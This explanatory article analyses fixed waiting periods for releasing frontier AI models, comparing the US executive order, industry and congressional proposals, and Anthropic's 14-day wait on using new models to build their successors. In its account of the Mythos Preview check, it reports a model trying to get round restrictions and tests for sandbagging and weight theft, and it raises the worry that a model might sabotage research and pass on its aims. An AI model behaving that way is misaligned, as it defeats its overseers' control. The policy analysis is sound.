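# Fixed waiting periods for releasing frontier AI models

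## What a fixed waiting period is and how it differs from triggered review

A fixed waiting period is a rule that a set minimum time must pass between a defined event and an action that the rule otherwise permits. For example, every new frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached) might have to wait 30 days between the end of its training and its public release, regardless of what testers find. Triggered review applies delay or scrutiny only to cases that a first assessment marks as high-stakes. Under such a rule, someone would assess each new model, hold back only those that look dangerous, and allow the others to be released immediately.

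The choice between a fixed waiting period and triggered review matters most when the first assessment is wrong. Suppose assessors examine ten dangerous models and pass three as safe. The miss rate, the share of dangerous models that the first assessment passes as safe, is then 30%. Triggered review does nothing about those three, however good its second stage is, because they never reach it. A fixed wait delays all three, along with every harmless model, because it is content-neutral, which means it applies regardless of what a model can do or how risky it looks.

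Most AI companies with a published safety policy have chosen triggered review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. A threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company's policy requires extra safeguards. Nine of the twelve also set conditions for halting a release. These measures depend on the company's own tests, so if those tests underestimate a model's abilities, no safeguard or halt follows. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had recommended much the same approach, in which a risk assessment determines whether and how a developer deploys a model. It also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, which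 is the weakness a fixed wait is supposed to cover.

Besides the length of a fixed wait, the drafter must decide the scope rule (which items are covered), the clock start (the event from which the days count), and whether the number of days is a floor or a ceiling. With a 30-day floor, 30 days must pass even if everyone finishes reviewing on day three. A ceiling is the most time a reviewer may take, so the developer can proceed as soon as the reviewer finishes. The US executive order of June 2026 sets a ceiling because it provides for government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains.

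A waiver is a power to shorten or skip the wait, usually for emergencies. In *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*, the legal scholar Josh Blackman (2013) proposed that every bill wait some months before a vote. Legislators could still pass an emergency law at once, but it would lapse after a set number of days unless a supermajority kept renewing it. A developer with an urgent security fix for a model already in use would want a similar exception. But a waiver brings back case-by-case judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as urgent, and that person can be mistaken or under pressure.

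### From training to public release

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data (pretraining), then shape its behaviour with further training (post-training). During training they save snapshots, which are working copies of the model at one moment, and staff often start using a snapshot before training is over. Internal use starts here. The term means a developer's use of its own model before or without public release, including use in building later models. The developer may then give a few outside partners access, and later make the model generally available.

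Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went partway along this path. Anthropic's system card for the model (a developer's published technical document on a model's abilities and risks) reports that a team spent 24 hours checking an early version before the company opened it to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, with no plan for general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Partner access and general release can also happen at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two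 versions of the same underlying model, one with strong safeguards for everybody and the other for organisations that go through a vetting programme.

A fixed waiting period could start when the developer finishes training the model, when staff first use it, when the developer files papers with a government, when outside testers or partners get access, or when the developer announces the model. The choice of starting point can matter more than the number of days. For example, a 30-day wait before any outside access to Mythos Preview would have delayed nothing if it had started with first internal use on 24 February, because it would have ended on 26 March, twelve days before the partners got the model. If it had started with the announcement on 7 April, it would have kept the partners out until 7 May.

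Other models had quite different timetables. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the internal period for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months. METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before its launch. A 30-day waiting period that began when METR got access would have delayed that launch by about nine days.

A fixed waiting period also has to specify whether a new snapshot of a model restarts the clock. In February, for example, Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview. If every new snapshot restarts the clock, a developer who keeps improving the model never reaches the end of the wait. But if none does, a developer can start the clock on a weak early version and release something much stronger 30 days later.

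A wait that applies only to public release also leaves internal use unrestricted, and some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a developer may be a model's only user temporarily or permanently. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. This is a small sample, but there are other reasons for concern. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure and security controls, and that outsiders examine them very little. A wait can apply to internal use instead, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does for using new models to help build their successors.

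### What a wait can do

The simplest effect of a waiting period is to give decision-makers time to reconsider. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that rules on the timing of laws can correct failures of deliberation and reduce problems that arise when legislators' interests differ from the public's. A company's leaders might likewise set a launch date because a rival launched last week, then change their minds after a month. This is probably the weakest reason for a wait on AI releases, since a launch takes long preparation and is seldom a pure impulse, and reflection alone gives the leaders no new information.

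New facts can come from outsiders, who may use the waiting period to examine the model and object to its release. For that they need access to the model, people who know how to test it, and someone who is required to consider their objections. A waiting period alone provides none of these. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, has a $15 million budget, which Sexton's *Check Before Launch* considers too small to assess models systematically. A 30-day wait would give CAISI time for testing without adding testers.

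Time can also let faults surface by themselves, as happened with Mythos Preview. During a 24-hour check, Anthropic kept the model out of the tools that would let it act on its own inside company systems, and a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But Anthropic says the check missed the most concerning behaviours the company eventually saw in the model, which it found only later, during monitored internal use.

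Anthropic gives several reasons: the automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and a one-day limit pushed the team towards the most blatant failures. Rarity alone explains a good deal. Later monitoring found the model trying to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of its outputs. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a tester who reads 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and a tester who reads 50,000 has a chance of over 99%.

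So the faults surfaced when many people used the model for real work, with monitoring in place. Leaving a model unused on a server for 30 days reveals nothing. A waiting period meant to find faults has to hold back the riskier step while allowing a smaller one, but Anthropic points out that the fewer people who have access during the test, the less the test resembles the use that follows. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect companies to find safety problems in internal systems mostly after those systems have failed, though they call this picture speculative because outsiders lack insight. The Mythos case is only one example, and it shows that a day was too short for that model, not whether 14 or 30 days would have been enough.

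If nobody examines the model during the wait, it only provides time to reconsider the release, because outsiders cannot object to a model they have not examined and any faults go unnoticed.

### Why "regardless of stakes" is a matter of degree

A fixed waiting period needs a scope rule, because no sensible rule would make every piece of software with some AI in it wait 30 days. Any scope rule involves some guess about which systems are high-stakes. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal to Congress would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favour building regulation around the developer's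 activities as a whole, with rules about particular models as one part.

These tests are based on the assumption that, as classes, large training runs and rich developers are more likely to produce something dangerous, so nobody has to judge the particular model. Such a test can still miss a leading model because, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, better data and new algorithms can produce one with less compute. A test like "more capable than any earlier model" needs more judgement, since somebody must choose how to measure capability. The US executive order relies on judgement even more, because the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision about which models are covered. A waiting period with that scope rule is close to triggered review.

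A practical way to place a rule on this scale is to ask how it treats a harmful model that looks harmless. A compute threshold delays the model if its training run was big enough, whereas official designation delays it only if the official recognizes the harm. A single rule can also move along the scale. Anthropic's 24-hour check began as a triggered step, introduced because early signs in training suggested a very capable model. The company then said it would repeat the check for future models, which brings it closer to a fixed step.

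### Waits, approvals and pauses

A fixed waiting period ends automatically, whereas under an approval rule the developer can't release a model until someone approves it. Sexton wants mandatory vetting of this general kind for frontier models, similar to the vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Anthropic's proposal to Congress would give the government legal authority to block or delay a deployment. The June executive order, by contrast, is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

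One proposed framework falls between a fixed waiting period and triggered review. It would require every frontier model to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

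| Rule | When the developer may go ahead | If the reviewer never finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait (a floor) | When the set time has passed | The model goes out when the time is up |
| Review with a deadline and no power to block (a ceiling) | When the reviewer finishes, or at the deadline | The model goes out at the deadline |
| Approval | When the reviewer says yes | The model stays back |
| Open-ended pause | When whoever imposed the pause lifts it | The model stays back |

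A plain wait, as in the first row, does not itself give anyone the power to stop a release. If a tester finds something alarming on day 20 of a 30-day wait, they have ten days to persuade the developer to stop the release or to find some other power that can stop it.

An open-ended pause has no set end date. In November 2026 Anthropic announced examples of several of these rules at once. Besides the 14-day wait, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That delay has a minimum length but no maximum. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security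 measures could keep up. That pause has no fixed end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". A fixed wait suits that position because everyone knows from the start when it will end.

The case for a fixed wait then depends on whether time reveals faults that the first assessment missed, and whether finding them justifies the drawbacks of waiting. If serious faults tend to appear within a few weeks of monitored use, a minimum wait of 30 days could reveal many of them. If they appear only after millions of outside users have tried the model, the same wait will reveal few. Waiting has drawbacks in both cases, including some for safety. Mythos Preview went to its first partners to use in cyber defence, and a longer wait would have delayed their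 access too.

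## Pre-release review windows for frontier models

The closest US equivalent to a waiting period for frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack computer systems, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that get early access and that the government helps to choose.

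The review window is a maximum, so a developer who hands over a model on Monday may send it to partners on Thursday. The window ends when partners get the model, not when the public does, so a developer could give partners access on day 30 and everyone else access on day 31. Press accounts tend to omit this detail. Scientific American, for example, describes the government looking at models before companies release them "more widely".

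The order's scope depends on only one kind of risk, the risk from hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The order therefore sets a triggered review with a maximum length, not a fixed wait in the strict sense. Because the test is secret, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, as the newsletter hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

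The order is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing scheme without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, an earlier, tougher draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for 14 days, though the White House has not confirmed that. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer timeline would slow product releases. Trump pulled the draft, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. If these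 reports are right, 30 days looks more like a compromise between 14 and 90 than an estimate of how long it takes to test a model.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, and officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

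Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap if the purpose is to catch dangerous models before release, because a waiting period is most useful when the release can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a closed model from its own servers but cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

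During the 30 days, according to Axios, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. These restrictions would make theft harder and prevent some internal use. But they may also make faults harder to find, because a small group of users is less likely to encounter the kind of behaviour that Mythos Preview showed only in wide internal use.

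Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. Reviewers then test roughly what the public will get, which avoids the problem with early snapshots. But if reviewers find a fault late, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch.

### GPT-5.6 and "de facto licensing"

By August the government had no finished framework but had already held back models from two companies. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on that model and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. The company said on 30 June that it would begin restoring access after the government lifted the controls, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

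Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. Quartz reports that CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

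This was quite different from the procedure in the order. The partners already had the model while CAISI was evaluating it, so the delay fell between partner access and public release, a stage for which the order sets no number of days. The delay also had no fixed end date. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, which announced the preview, promised general availability only "in the coming weeks". NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

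OpenAI's own assessment would not have delayed the release. It had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. He later described the review as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The 13-day delay may therefore have improved the model's safeguards, but Altman's remark is weak evidence of this because he needs the reviewers' goodwill.

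A fixed 30-day wait starting with the preview would have delayed GPT-5.6's public release by 17 days, to 26 July, but everyone would have known the date in advance. OpenAI objected that the actual restrictions kept its best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. That objection applies more strongly to the longer wait.

Critics have called the resulting system de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic turned every later "request" into a threat. It points out that officials could secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner and not the other, or hold back one company's model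 while a favoured competitor released its own. The James Madison Institute similarly worries that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may say.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts. But the GPT-5.6 case shows that a fixed wait has an advantage apart from catching dangers, because officials cannot offer a shorter delay in return for a favour if the law sets the number of days. They could still play favourites in deciding which models must wait, but much less easily if that depends on training compute than if it depends on a classified test.

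The administration has since moved on to company controls. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with industry, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord is nonbinding. In December its government and company leaders agreed to deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These deadlines are for putting safeguards in place, so a company could meet all of them and still release a model the day it finishes training.

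### Proposals from developers and Congress

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers fund an independent standards body, similar to the one that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would test models for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities, and he wanted it running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

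In the essay, which Marcus quotes in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Hassabis proposes that developers at first voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Fortune (2026) instead reports that they would submit models "at least" 30 days before, which would make 30 days the minimum rather than the maximum. Once the tests had proved reliable, Hassabis would require models to pass them before entering the US market, which would turn the voluntary window into an approval rule.

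OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation with a deadline and no power to block a release. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, that several of the required tests do not exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies it will be testing. If Congress started the deadline before CAISI had those methods, companies would release models on schedule with some of the worst risks unexamined.

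Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's June 2026 proposal for a government blocking power. The proposal includes fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. Developers would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The summary doesn't set a number of days for any of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Amodei wants the blocking power "from Day 1", but Anthropic's summary allows policymakers to begin with a lighter approach.

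*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for testing and set no binding federal safety standards. It revises a July bill, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

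| Proposal | Clock start | Length | If the reviewer is late | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Government gets access | Up to 30 days before partner release | Developer may go ahead | None in the order |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Standards body gets the model | Up to 30 days before release | Developer may go ahead | None |
| Hassabis, mandatory stage | Not specified | Not specified | No US release without a pass | Yes, by withholding a pass |
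| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluation before release | A deadline for CAISI | Developer may go ahead | None |
| Anthropic's framework | None in the summary | None in the summary | Not specified in the summary | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | None reported | Release still needs approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before internal or external deployment | None reported | None reported | Yes |

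No proposal in the table sets a fixed waiting period. Those that specify a number of days use it as a maximum, and most of those that include a power to block a release give no time limit. An approval rule with no deadline could delay a model for three days or a year, so anyone judging the MONITOR Act would want to know how long the reviewer may take. Hashim and colleagues report no review period for any of the three bills.

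The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three described as covering internal deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. But most of its measures, apart from the power to issue emergency halting orders, would start only after 18 months. Anthropic went from a limited Mythos Preview to general release of a model of the same class in about two months, so several generations of models could come out before the testing begins.

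### European and Chinese duties

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or after learning that it will. The developer does not have to delay release after notifying. The rule for which models are covered is close to content-neutral, since the duty applies before anyone has tested the model.

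The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which dates from July 2025, adds a report on the model's risks and safeguards. A developer who signs the code must send the report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In some circumstances the developer can send a shorter interim report by then and deliver the full one up to 15 business days after release. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine one who refuses, but the law does not make the developer wait for the Commission to review the report before releasing the model.

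China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2022 filing rules, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, and the regulator has 30 working days to process a complete filing. Read literally, the filing rules allow a company to launch before it files.

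China's registration requirement is stricter in practice. The James Madison Institute, which opposes pre-release vetting in the United States, says it has become a licensing regime in which the government can veto AI products. The 30 working days, about six weeks, cover the handling of a complete filing but not the work of satisfying officials beforehand, so they are a poor guide to how long a Chinese developer waits. The American order set out a voluntary window, but within a few months OpenAI was waiting for the government's agreement, so the published number of days is a poor guide there too.

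### Do tests create queues?

The industry's main complaint about the 90-day draft was delay. The version associated with Sacks is that mandatory testing creates queues. A 30-day review can delay a model by much more than 30 days if other models are ahead of it. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, argues that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors.

Waiting for a test to start could delay a release by more than the test itself. Suppose five developers each submit two models a year, at random times, and one team tests them one by one. If each test takes 30 days, the team is busy for 300 days a year, or about 82% of the time. The standard formula for the average wait before a test starts is ρS / (2(1 − ρ)), where S is the length of a test and ρ is the share of time the team is busy. Here the average wait is about 69 days. If each test takes 15 days, it falls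 to about five days.

These numbers are only an illustration, since CAISI can test more than one model at a time and developers may avoid submitting models at the same time. But they suggest that the objection is right about an understaffed tester and much weaker against one with spare capacity. Halving the length of the test cuts the queue by more than nine-tenths, and a second team would also shorten it a lot. Khan thinks that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a market of private assessors. FRONTIER and MONITOR instead bring in outside organisations. The SAFE AI draft's evaluators would already be inside the company and could perhaps start work before a model is finished.

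Another reply is to set a deadline, much as drug regulators work to target dates. OpenAI's blueprint guarantees that a slow evaluator cannot hold up a release indefinitely, but a deadline also lets some models escape testing. In the example with 30-day tests, if developers may release after 30 days and the team never starts a test it cannot finish in time, about 45% of models would go out untested because they arrived while the team was busy, regardless of how dangerous they were.

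A fixed wait does not create a queue, because ten models can go through the same 30-day period at once. The developer knows the release date as soon as the wait begins, however busy the testers are. But with the same single team, the same 45% of models would still reach the public untested, just 30 days later than without the rule.

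## Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a fixed waiting period for using new models in its own research, not for releasing them. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model from the first day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks it as far too weak.

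The 14-day wait starts when training ends. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover the model snapshots that staff often start using before then. Applying the scope rule also takes some judgement, because the wording doesn't make clear whether "the frontier" means Anthropic's own best model or the best model anywhere, or how the company will measure an advance.

Amodei wants Congress to set a longer wait for all frontier companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. The legal wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving in small steps. Five versions, each 5% better than the last, together make a 28% improvement, though no single step looks significant. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each version to be compared with the best model that has already completed its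 wait.

### Recursive self-improvement

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei describes a range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years had models write code for filtering training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Parekh places current practice in between, with AI doing most of the work of designing experiments, writing code and grading results while people supervise.

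One danger is that each model shortens the time people have to check the next. Another is that a model with a hidden fault could pass it on to the next one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that making developers use older models for AI research delays the point at which a model could sabotage that research and train its successor to share its aims.

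A wait on public release can't prevent either, because the whole process can happen inside the company. Under a 30-day release wait, a developer could start using its new model to work on the successor on day one and gain a month of faster research before the launch. If it never released the model, the wait would never apply. Unreleased models also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, but that the acceleration is clear once the internal models are included.

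Anthropic's rule has the opposite gap. It does not restrict release, so Anthropic could sell a model to other AI developers, who could use it in their research while its own researchers waited. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes such internal-only rules from "uniform" ones that also cover outside use. Anthropic's separate pause on general release mostly closes this gap for now.

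The rule lets staff use the model for other work during the wait, and 14 days of monitored use would probably reveal more faults than the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview did. But the rule does not itself require anyone to look for faults, nor does it extend the wait if someone finds one. Amodei's proposed law would separately require a risk assessment each time a company begins using a new frontier model internally.

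### How much research time a wait costs

A 14-day wait does not cost Anthropic 14 days of research, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose they make one unit of progress a day with the old model and would make two with the new one. Over 14 days they make 14 units instead of 28, and they then need seven days with the new model to make up the difference. In general, a wait of W days costs this many days of research:

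W × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

| Research speed with the new model (old model = 1) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

These ratios are illustrative and refer to the speed of research as a whole. A model that doubles the work researchers get done may not double progress, because experiments also need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a new model doubled labour and compute stayed the same, research would go about 1.46 times as fast, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 4.4 days.

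The best public evidence on the real ratio comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments.

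Even if AI caused the whole doubling, it need not have come from a single model. If four successive models contributed equally, each would have made research about 1.19 times as fast as its predecessor did, and a 14-day wait would set research back by just over two days. So the rule probably slows Anthropic's research only a little at present.

The wait would delay research more as models contributed more to it. If a new model made research five times as fast, the work done during the 14-day wait would have taken about 3 days with the model, so the company would lose about 11 days. With larger speedups, the loss for any one model approaches the full 14 days but never exceeds it. This is useful in a rule against runaway self-improvement, because the rule restricts research most when models are speeding it up most, and nobody has to decide when that point has come.

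That decision is hard even for people with unusual access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A rule triggered by that threshold might have started late, whereas a fixed wait would have applied either way.

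The delays also add up over successive models. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and calculates that six 14-day waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. By the formula above, the six waits would delay research by 14 days if each model makes it 1.2 times as fast, or by 42 days if each model doubles its speed.

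More detailed modelling gives similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the rule using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with an AI model that was only slightly worse.

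Eli Lifland, of the same group, estimates delays to earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not confirm each other independently. The longer wait in Lifland's calculation also covers every incremental improvement from January 2027, so a law limited to "significantly" better models would probably cause shorter delays.

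### The training delay and the release pause

The 14-day wait is separate from Anthropic's delay in training its next model and its pause on general release, though the three are easy to confuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), for example, is mostly about the training delay. The release pause lasts until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and it does not by itself stop staff from using a new model to build its successor.

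The training delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that he described two results so far: the delay freed more staff for security work, and the company repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

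Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the same six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, whereas Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

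The estimate of two to three days applies only to the training delay. In Lifland's modelling, the 14-day wait has a larger effect because Anthropic would repeat it for every new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once.

### Is 14 days too short?

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down so that work on safety could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", and conclude that the waits he proposed would not achieve this. If delay grew in proportion to the length of the wait, their 60-day result would imply that a one-year delay needs a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in their results a 60-day wait adds less delay per day of waiting than a 14-day wait does.

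Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested in August that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Suppose a developer trains a new model every three months, and each makes research 1.2 times as fast as the one before. Under a nine-month rule, its researchers would always be three models behind and would work at about 58% of the speed possible with the newest model. Under a 14-day rule, they would be one model behind for about two weeks in every 13 and lose less than 3% of their progress.

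Amodei replies that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The first point is true, but it is a weak defence of 14 days if the wait sets research back by only two or three days. A better defence is that the wait gives the company practice. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, also sees value in that practice.

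Critics also object that the rule is voluntary. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the wait when it becomes expensive. The company's shares began trading in November, and The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

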